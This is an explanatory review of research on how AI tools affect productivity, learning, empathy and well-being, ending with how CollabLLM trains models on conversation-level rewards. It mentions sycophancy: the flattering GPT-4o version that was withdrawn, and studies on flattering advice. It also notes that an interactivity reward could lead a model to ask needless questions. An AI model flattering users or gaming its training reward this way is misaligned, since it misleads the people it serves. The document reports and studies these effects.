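The team considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, already knew their projects well, and worked on large, complex code. The tools were also unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. With only 246 tasks, though, comparisons between subgroups are suggestive at best.

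Becker and colleagues thought AI might help a lot with small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they didn't conclude that it slows programmers down in general. Some participants also found working with AI less tiring. A person might reasonably accept slower work if it's easier, but that would look like a loss if only time were measured.

The trial also shows how counting output can mislead. On tasks with AI, programmers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast. Those tasks took 19% longer, but the programmers still wrote roughly a quarter more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.24). A company that counted lines would have recorded a clear gain even though the work took longer.

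### Feeling faster

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. After reading a description of the trial, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The programmers misjudged AI's effect on how long tasks took, but they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

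The developers had little chance to find this out from personal experience, because each did only about 15 tasks, all different. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, gave a personal estimate ranging from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup. The same participant described looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, a habit that was more common outside the trial. Developers may not think of time lost that way as part of the task.

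Beliefs about AI have become more optimistic since then. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording. One would expect this gap if people were using AI for work they would otherwise have skipped.

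METR doubts even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. METR could look at public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they could have overcorrected. Subtracting the 2025 error from the 2026 answers would not reliably correct them, because both the tools and people's experience with them have changed.

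Saved time may also not lead to extra output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found in a representative survey of Korean workers that AI reduced working time by 3.8%, but that time savings had almost no correlation with changes in output. Workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure during the working day. An employer who counted only finished jobs would find no benefit, even though the workers had gained free time.

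### The second trial and the missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, who did more than 800 tasks across 143 projects.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
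| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) called the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because of who and what was missing from it. In that data, the returning programmers appeared to have gone from losing time to saving it, though both of the later intervals include zero.

More programmers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

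Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The programmer submits the six and keeps the four back to do with AI. METR would then measure a saving of 5%, while the average over all ten is

(6 × 5% + 4 × 60%) / 10 = 27%

The random draw can't correct this, because it happens after the programmer has chosen what to submit. Recruiting ten times as many programmers who behaved the same way would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

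Some programmers were less likely to finish the tasks they had submitted if they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the tasks they did finish would make work without AI look faster than it is. Some also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

Agents made it unclear how to time a task. Suppose an agent works on a bug for 60 minutes while the programmer spends 15 minutes directing it and 45 on something else. If the bug would have taken an hour by hand, AI saved either no time or 75% of it, depending on whether the programmer records 60 minutes or 15. METR judged this problem less serious than the missing people and tasks, but it will matter more as people run more agents at once.

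METR thinks that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that programmers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than those in early 2025. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, but regards the data as very weak evidence of how large the change was.

The blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to estimate how much the missing tasks could matter, in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI saved 6% of programmers' time overall, 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The programmer who seemed to gain most saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and programmers were missing and that they resembled the high end of the data, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. The true figure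 could also be higher, because cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90%, and the submitted data don't show how many such tasks people kept back.

### Support desks and company software teams

Trials in companies have mostly found gains. In one of the best-known studies, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so agents who had it could be compared with those still waiting. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour, with the largest improvements among less experienced and less skilled agents. A staged rollout provides weaker evidence than random assignment because managers may choose who goes first based on factors related to the agents' performance.

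*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied support agents on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, who handle refunds, exchanges and late deliveries for several customers at once. Alibaba gave a randomly chosen group of agents an assistant it had developed in 2023, which diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested a solution. Agents could send the assistant's messages, change them or ignore them.

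Because agents didn't always use the assistant, the team estimated the effect of having access to it and the effect of using it. In the simplest case,

effect of use = effect of access / share of chats in which agents use it

If access shortened the average chat by 6% and agents used the assistant in 60% of chats, using it would shorten a chat by 10%, assuming access made no difference in the other 40%. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool needs the effect of access, since some staff will always ignore it. METR's 19% is also an effect of access, because the programmers used no AI in 16% of the recorded tasks where they could have.

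On average, Alibaba's assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. The higher ratings therefore seem to reflect quicker, more pleasant conversations rather than more solved problems. Customers still benefit somewhat from quicker chats.

Among the fifth of agents with the highest ratings before the experiment, those who used the assistant received lower ratings and had more customers return with the same problem than equally rated agents without access. Because the two groups had similar ratings beforehand, regression to the mean alone doesn't explain the difference. Ni and colleagues found that the top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from a given chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. The assistant may have disrupted a routine that already worked well.

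*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomized trials with software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. A random subset of the 4,867 developers got a version of GitHub Copilot that suggests completions for code as they type. They finished 26% more tasks. The standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%, so the size of the effect is uncertain even with thousands of participants. The published version adds that results varied between the three companies.

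According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran these trials, and the researchers analysed the data. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Less experienced programmers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

### Why the results differ

Finishing 26% more tasks in the same working hours means spending about 21% less time on each task (1 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 0.79), whereas METR's first trial found that tasks took 19% more time. The results are about 40 percentage points apart, but the trials differed in almost every respect, so both could be right.

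Experience is the difference with the most evidence behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* notes larger gains for less experienced workers in both customer service and software. A new support agent learns from the assistant what a good reply looks like, while an expert spends time reading suggestions they could have written themselves. METR's programmers were an extreme case because they knew their projects better than almost anyone. An illustrator who is already good at chasing late payments would probably gain less from a chatbot than one who has never done it.

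The tasks differed too. Taobao's refunds follow standard procedures that a model can learn, whereas a mature software project has many unwritten rules. The tools also differed. A programmer can dismiss a suggested line of code in a second, but checking an agent's attempt at a whole task can take much longer. Cui and colleagues counted finished tasks, which programmers can make smaller, while Becker and colleagues defined each task in advance.

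None of these trials varied experience, task and tool separately, so they can't show how much each one affects the results. METR could have learned more about the effects of experience and task by having its programmers also work on projects they had never seen. A company should be wary of applying the average effect from another workplace to its own staff, and should check whether its best people benefit.

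### When nobody will work without AI

A control group without AI costs more each year. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. The answer was hypothetical and the salaries were estimates, but it suggests why $50 an hour didn't persuade people to do half their work without AI. Working without AI is also a less realistic comparison than it used to be, because many people have built their habits around these tools.

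METR proposed several ways to address this. Shorter trials with higher pay should reduce refusals, but they leave people little time to adapt. Randomizing programmers rather than tasks would stop people from withholding individual tasks. But the programmers who most dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Giving everyone the same fixed task would prevent withholding completely, but the trial would lose the real work that made the first one valuable.

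METR has also estimated time savings without a control group. In METR (2026), a model used 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code in January 2026 to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The author treats these as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. In one small check, work that the staff member wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. People also spend part of the day on other things, so someone who is four times as fast for four hours and spends four more in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done.

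The person who saved the most time also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3, while everyone else averaged 1.5 or fewer. In METR's trials, programmers worked through tasks one at a time, so the trials may have missed much of what people gain from running several agents at once. But running more agents may also mean doing more jobs of little value, and one person is too small a sample to tell whether it does.

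Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used output data instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming that code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. If AI-assisted code were 47% longer for the same work, as in METR's first trial, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 5.4 times, which is still large.

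METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a whole company's progress instead. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. A company's progress is closer to value than a count of lines of code is, but METR had no equivalent company without AI to compare Anthropic with.

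### Comparing one model with another

People who refuse to work without AI may still agree to work with an older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't withhold the tasks that AI does best. But one task can't represent a programmer's job, and this one suits AI unusually well because a computer can measure every improvement immediately.

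*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied a similar change of model in people's own work. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, a US export control directive made Anthropic withdraw it from all customers for 19 days. Hua compared 297 programmers who had used it on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout and never used Fable 5.

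The method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. If Fable 5 users' results had fallen by three points during the suspension and everyone else's by two, Hua would have attributed one point of the fall to losing Fable 5. This works only if the two groups' results would have changed by the same amount without the suspension.

Fable 5 scored 80.0% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Yet access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied other Claude upgrades in 2026 and found that programmers who switched to a newer model merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

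The share of pull requests that were merged couldn't have risen much, because it was already about 93% before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of these pull requests, 95% of those merged were merged by their own authors, so a merge mostly shows that the programmer was satisfied. The weekly count has no such ceiling, and its interval makes a jump of more than about 10% in the first week unlikely. But a programmer who finished the same work in half the time and then stopped working would look unchanged on both measures, as would one who made each pull request better. Hua's title therefore claims more than merges can show.

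METR's pilot and Hua's study may both be right about their own tasks. A script can always run a little faster, so a stronger model has room to help. It has less room with pull requests, because most are either done or not, and Hua suggests that programmers mainly hand over work the older model could already do. The studies also used different older models, Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot and the newer Opus 4.8 in Hua's comparison group.

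A company about to upgrade its language model could ask all staff to list their planned tasks, then give a random half of the staff the new model a month early. Managers who don't know who got it would judge the value of the finished work. Nobody would have to work without AI, so people would have less reason to refuse to take part or to withhold tasks from the study. The experiment would measure only the gain from one model to the next. Multiplying the gains from several upgrades wouldn't give the total gain over having no AI, because the tasks people think are worth doing change with each new model.

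## Trials that follow people after they use a model

A field experiment can show that an illustrator writes emails faster with a chatbot. But the experiment usually ends when the work does, so it can't show whether the illustrator has become better or worse at chasing late payments. To find that out, researchers have to test people again later, without the model.

### Doing better now and worse later

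Being stuck is slow and unpleasant, but working out what went wrong is often how people learn. A model that supplies the answer improves the work and removes that practice. The same model could also speed up learning by explaining a mistake that the person would never have found alone. To see which happens, researchers let a random half of a group practise with the model, then test everyone without it. This gives two comparisons:

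effect during use = practice score with the model − practice score without it

effect afterwards = test score of those who had the model − test score of those who didn't

The two effects can have opposite signs, and a company can't detect the second from its usage logs. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap". Logs cover huge numbers of people using skills they already have, while the experiments that can detect new skills are small. The paper argues that neither method could show whether AI is eroding learning at scale, but it doesn't argue that this is happening.

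Some researchers also test people before they get the model. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final round. But they may have asked because they were struggling, in which case they would probably have done worse in the final round anyway. Adjusting for first-round scores removes only part of this problem, so the strongest evidence comes from trials that randomly assign who gets the model.

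### Maths practice with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports such a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The trial ran in the autumn term of 2023 and covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam with no books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

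The team assigned whole classrooms to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only books and notes. Another also had a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had a tutor version of the same chatbot. Its hidden instructions included the correct solution, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a direction to give hints rather than answers.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
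| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with books and notes, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was 5.4 points, though the standard error implies it could be anywhere from about 1 to 10. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but barely changed exam scores. A school that judged the two chatbots by practice scores would have thought both were helping.

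The students couldn't tell how the chatbots had affected their learning either. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor version thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

The chatbot could have done harm by giving wrong answers, or simply by giving students answers. When the team sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes sharply lowered practice scores but had little clear effect on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues therefore think students did worse on the exam mainly because they had used the chatbot as a "crutch". If they are right, a newer model that always solves the problem would raise practice scores further without fixing the loss on the exam.

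The tutor version differed from the ordinary one in two ways, so the trial can't show whether the hints or the correct solutions did more to prevent the loss. The exam also came straight after the practice, so it didn't measure how much students remembered later.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Adults learning at work have more freedom over how they use a model. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none had used before. Half, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the complete solution. The rest had the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

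The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the group without AI, out of a maximum of 27. (The paper reports this as 17%, but it is 15% of the maximum.) The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, though with 26 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four people without AI ran out of time.

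The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI had run into one. People who supervise AI-written code need to be able to find errors in it.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

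| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the code written, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
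| Repeatedly asked the assistant to find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The top three ways of using the assistant preserved learning, and two of them included having it write code. Typing the code out by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions about concepts may already have understood more than those who pasted in error messages. A trial would have to assign the approach at random to find out whether the approach itself matters, as the Turkish school did with its two chatbots.

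The programmers also had little reason to learn. They earned a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could. Some in the AI group later wrote that they felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. At a real job, they might have taken more care with a library they would need again, or been under even more pressure to hurry. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which require less of the user than a chat assistant.

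*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce any limit on AI, so two people with the same results there may differ greatly in skill. Yao linked the users to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practicing. But nobody assigned these people to use or avoid AI, so the records can't show how much of the difference in skill AI caused.

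### Practice that made people better

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reported a good effect after training. In the study, 968 Americans each held three four-minute text conversations in which their task was to support a model playing someone in trouble, such as a colleague who had lost a job or a person whose parent had died.

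Between conversations, a random quarter of participants got feedback from an AI coach on what they had written. Another quarter watched two videos totalling 90 seconds, another got both, and the rest got neither. The coach encouraged participants to ask questions, acknowledge feelings and show that they had understood, and to avoid giving unwanted advice, talking about themselves or playing down the problem.

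Overall scores for these behaviours rose by 0.55 standard deviations with the videos, 0.98 with the coach and 1.26 with both. The improvement was too large to be measurement noise for 22% of people with the coach, compared with 3% of those with no training. Few people copied the coach's wording, and full phrases that it had recommended appeared in only 1.3% of later conversations.

Participants did their own writing and the coach commented on their attempts, which may be why they improved when the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot did not. People also seem to need outside feedback on this skill. Although 87% of participants thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", the automated judge rated only 9% that highly.

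That judge and the coach both ran on GPT-4o and used the same list of good and bad behaviours, so the training could have taught people merely to raise the judge's scores. To check, the team showed pairs of conversations to 150 other people, who tended to prefer the ones with higher scores. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an outsider would prefer someone's conversation after coaching about two thirds of the time. But their fitted curve gives 51% for a one-point difference in score and 65% for a five-point difference, which suggests a figure nearer 58% for the coach's average gain of 2.9 points.

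The whole session took about 20 minutes, and people had their final conversations right after the coaching. Nobody checked whether they still wrote this way a month later, or whether their messages helped a real grieving friend.

### Four weeks of chatting

Loneliness can't be scored against correct answers, so trials of well-being rely on questionnaires. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, followed 981 people for four weeks. It assigned each person to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. It measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

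None of these assignments had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their group.

The trial can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely, because it randomized the kind of conversation, not the amount. Suppose ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness, but lonely people chat for 20 minutes a day and everyone else for five. The heavy users will be lonelier at the end of the month because they were lonelier at the start. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would help, but it wouldn't account for events during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel worse and then chat more. Researchers could settle the question in a trial by asking a random half of regular users to cut down.

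The lack of an effect is also easy to misread because, as the newsletter article *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* points out, the trial had no group without ChatGPT. It can show that voice and topic made no detectable difference to loneliness, but not whether chatting for a month leaves people more or less lonely than not chatting.

A month-long trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. People's mood rose by 2.5 percentage points more during chats with a relationship-seeking model than with one that avoided relationships. The benefit shrank over repeated conversations, which a single-session test would have missed, and people's psychological and social health didn't improve.

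*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships over 21 days. The study had 183 participants. If they were split into two equal groups, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

### Advice that people followed

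*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, of what people did after a single conversation with a model. 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

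By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had only chatted about things like hobbies, so "following advice" may sometimes have meant very little. But people reported following more than 60% of the advice that an automated judge rated as high-stakes. They were slightly more likely to report following advice when the model had personal details about them (77.7%) than when it didn't (73.6%).

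Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. At the second survey the difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.04, so the advice had no detectable lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. As in the ChatGPT trial, everyone used a chatbot, so the results don't show whether either kind of chat was better than none.

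Even so, without the control group, a reader might have blamed the model's advice for well over a hundred cases of worsening symptoms of depression or anxiety. Between 6% and 8% of people in each condition had clearly worse symptoms at the second survey, including the control group, who had talked about hobbies.

The trial's results are reassuring only for conditions like its own. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, though only 22 participants would have received one without it. The participants came from the general population and had one conversation each, so the trial can't show what happens to someone in a crisis who talks to a chatbot every night.

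### What a longer trial would have to solve

Choosing what to measure is difficult because one person can want several things from the same model. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients kept diaries for four weeks. They used models to weigh up treatment decisions, prepare to talk to doctors, understand medical terms and feel less alone. A trial that measured only the decisions would not show whether patients felt less alone. But if a trial measures 20 outcomes with the usual threshold for significance, about one will look significant by chance even if the model has no effect. Researchers could ask people at the start what they hope to get from the model and measure that, but a student who wants better grades and one who wants to understand algebra would need different tests.

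Later measurements are more useful but harder to get. The tests in the Turkish school, the Trio study and the empathy trial all took place within minutes of the session. The gaps they measured might close as everyone forgets the material, or widen if later lessons build on it. If an effect halves over a year, a trial needs about four times as many people to detect it. Three weeks is also too short to judge much career advice. If the illustrator follows a chatbot's suggestion to drop the late-paying client, they may lose a third of their income right away and find better clients only much later.

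Some people also stop answering. In the advice trial, the missing 5% hardly affect the result. The share of people who followed the advice would fall from 75.6% to about 72% if none of the missing people had followed it, and rise to about 77% if they all had. If 30% had been missing, the true share could be anywhere from 53% to 83%. Keeping 95% of people for three weeks after one chat is much easier than keeping them for a year.

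Some people in the control group will use AI anyway. METR's programmers refused to work without it, and in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it secretly. Stricter warnings only reduced this to 25%. If those people lose as much learning as the AI group does, the measured effect shrinks by a quarter. The team had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings, and such checks would be hard to keep up for months in people's homes.

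The model may also change during a trial. If a trial of ChatGPT had been running in April 2025, some participants would have spent a few days with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI then withdrew. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the version, as the UK team did, though theirs was 18 months old when the results came out. A trial that compares two designs, such as hints and full answers, on the same model may stay useful for longer than one that tests a particular product, because designers can apply the result to the next model.

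Most of these trials asked only the user how things went. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments in which flattering advice made people less willing to act for the good of others, and in which longer exposure affected how satisfied they were with their social lives. The illustrator may feel better after a chatbot agrees that the client is a crook, but a trial that asks only the illustrator would miss any effect on the client. A trial could also survey partners or colleagues, with their consent. It would then need to assign whole households or teams, as the Turkish trial assigned classrooms.

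### What users ask for and what they would endorse later

A better trial wouldn't settle what a model should do when its immediate and later effects on a person conflict. If a student asks for the answer late at night, the model can give it or offer a hint that the student might later be grateful for.

The first argument for serving the request is that users know things about their lives that the model doesn't. The student may have finished the work that matters and want to sleep. The illustrator wants to be paid and may not want to get better at writing reminders. For people like this, a lower score on a later test is no loss. Withholding help from adults for their own good is also open to the charge of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices because one claims to know better. Here a company would be doing this to millions of people at once, while knowing little about any of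 them and having its own interest in what they do next.

The opposing argument is that what people ask for in the moment can be a poor guide to what they want. Most of the Turkish students presumably wanted to pass the exam, but they asked for answers in a way that made passing less likely, and they didn't notice. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK institute, Gausen (2025) described people who sought more and more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Gausen argues that training models on short-term preferences may select for the features that cause this. A model tuned to please people in the moment isn't neutral either, because its developer has chosen which of its users' wishes to serve.

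Later endorsement is hard to measure, though, and a company could easily misjudge it. In the advice trial, people who had followed the model's advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The difference was just as large for advice about hobbies, so some people may approve of whatever they have done. The students who had the tutor version were also pleased with it, and wrongly believed it had raised their exam scores.

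The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether anyone can predict what a user will later endorse better than the user can. A maths teacher often can, because the goal is clear and the exam measures it, and schools already decide how children practise. The case for overriding adults who use a model for company is much weaker, because the trials so far can't show how much chatting is good for anyone.

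Letting people decide in advance can reduce the conflict. Shen and Tamkin point to learning modes in ChatGPT and Claude Code, which users can turn on when they want to understand the work as well as finish it. This answers much of the objection that the restriction is paternalistic, since the user chose it. It's still unclear what the model should do when someone turns the mode on in September and demands the answer the night before a deadline. If the user is an adult, it seems right for the model to remind them of their earlier choice once and then give the answer.

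Researchers could test how well this works by extending the kind of trial that ImpactBench needs. They would compare a version of a model that gives full answers with one that starts with hints. They could recruit adults who say they want to learn something and let everyone switch to full answers at any time. Three months later, participants would take a test without AI, then see examples of both versions and choose which they wish they had been given. If people who had full answers did worse on the test and wished they'd had hints, developers would have a good reason to make hints the default for people who say they want to learn. If they did worse but still preferred full answers, developers would have a much weaker case for starting with hints.

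## Training models for the whole conversation

A developer who wants an assistant to start with hints, or to ask a question before answering, has to train it to do so. The usual training discourages this because developers have mostly scored one reply at a time in *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for replies that score well.

Suppose the illustrator types "firm but friendly email, late invoice", and the model can either write the email or ask whether the client has said when they will pay. A grader who sees only that reply will probably prefer the email, because it gives the illustrator something to send. A model trained on many such comparisons learns to answer at once and guess whatever is missing. When Laban and colleagues split one instruction over several messages, they traced many failures to this behavior.

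A *conversation-level reward* scores a reply by how the whole conversation turns out. The question then scores well if the illustrator's answer leads to a better email. But the rest of the conversation hasn't happened yet when the model replies, and no company could hire enough people to play out every alternative, so researchers have a user simulator continue the conversation.

### How CollabLLM scores a reply

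Several later papers build on a method from Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, who trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to work with users on documents, code and maths. At each point in a practice conversation, the method has five steps:

1. The model writes several possible replies.
2. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini with a description of the user's goal, continues the conversation from each reply for up to two more turns. It does this three times per reply, because users can react in different ways.
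3. A program and a language-model judge score each of the resulting conversations.
4. The average of the three scores becomes the reply's reward.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write the replies with the highest rewards.

In symbols, the reward for a reply *m* is

reward(*m*) = average of *R*(*h*, *m*, *f*) over the simulated continuations *f*

where *h* is the conversation so far. The score for a whole conversation is

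*R* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final result with a reference, such as an existing article or a set of tests for code. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, weighted by λ. The judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

The table applies this formula to the illustrator's email. The scores are invented, but λ is 0.0001, which is the paper's setting for documents.

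| First reply | What the simulated user does | Task success | Tokens | Interactivity | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the email | Spots the late fee and corrects it | 0.6 | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Writes the email | Needs two corrections | 0.6 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Writes the email | Accepts it, late fee included | 0.3 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Asks about payment | Mentions Friday's promise | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.40 |
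| Asks about payment | Mentions it, then adjusts the tone | 0.9 | 1,500 | 0.7 | 1.45 |
| Asks about payment | Replies "just write it" | 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

The email's reward is 0.73, the average of its three rows, and the question's is 1.25, so training would favour the question. If the program had scored task success after the first reply alone, the question would have received no reward.

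In this example, interactivity accounts for 0.30 of the 0.52 difference, more than the better email does. Training on these scores could therefore encourage a model to ask questions even when the answers don't improve the result.

In a coding example from Wu and colleagues, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote it at once, but the function also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested, and the final code was still wrong after corrections. The trained model first asked about such choices, and its final code passed every test. A judge rating helpfulness from the first replies alone preferred the immediate code, but the questions scored much higher when the scoring took in the next two or three turns.

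### What CollabLLM's results measure

The paper compares the trained model with Llama 3.1 8B without this training, both on its own and with a long instruction to be proactive and ask clarifying questions. The table shows results with simulated users for the version of CollabLLM that trained on fresh conversations as it improved.

| Measure | Plain model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
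| Documents: similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity on documents, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues summarize this as 18.5% better task performance and 46.3% better interactivity than the best baselines. These are relative gains averaged over the three tasks. In absolute terms, task performance rose by two to four points, and the trained model still failed most of the coding and maths problems. (The maths part of the 46.3% uses the plain model as its baseline. Against the model told to ask questions, the average would be 44.4%.)

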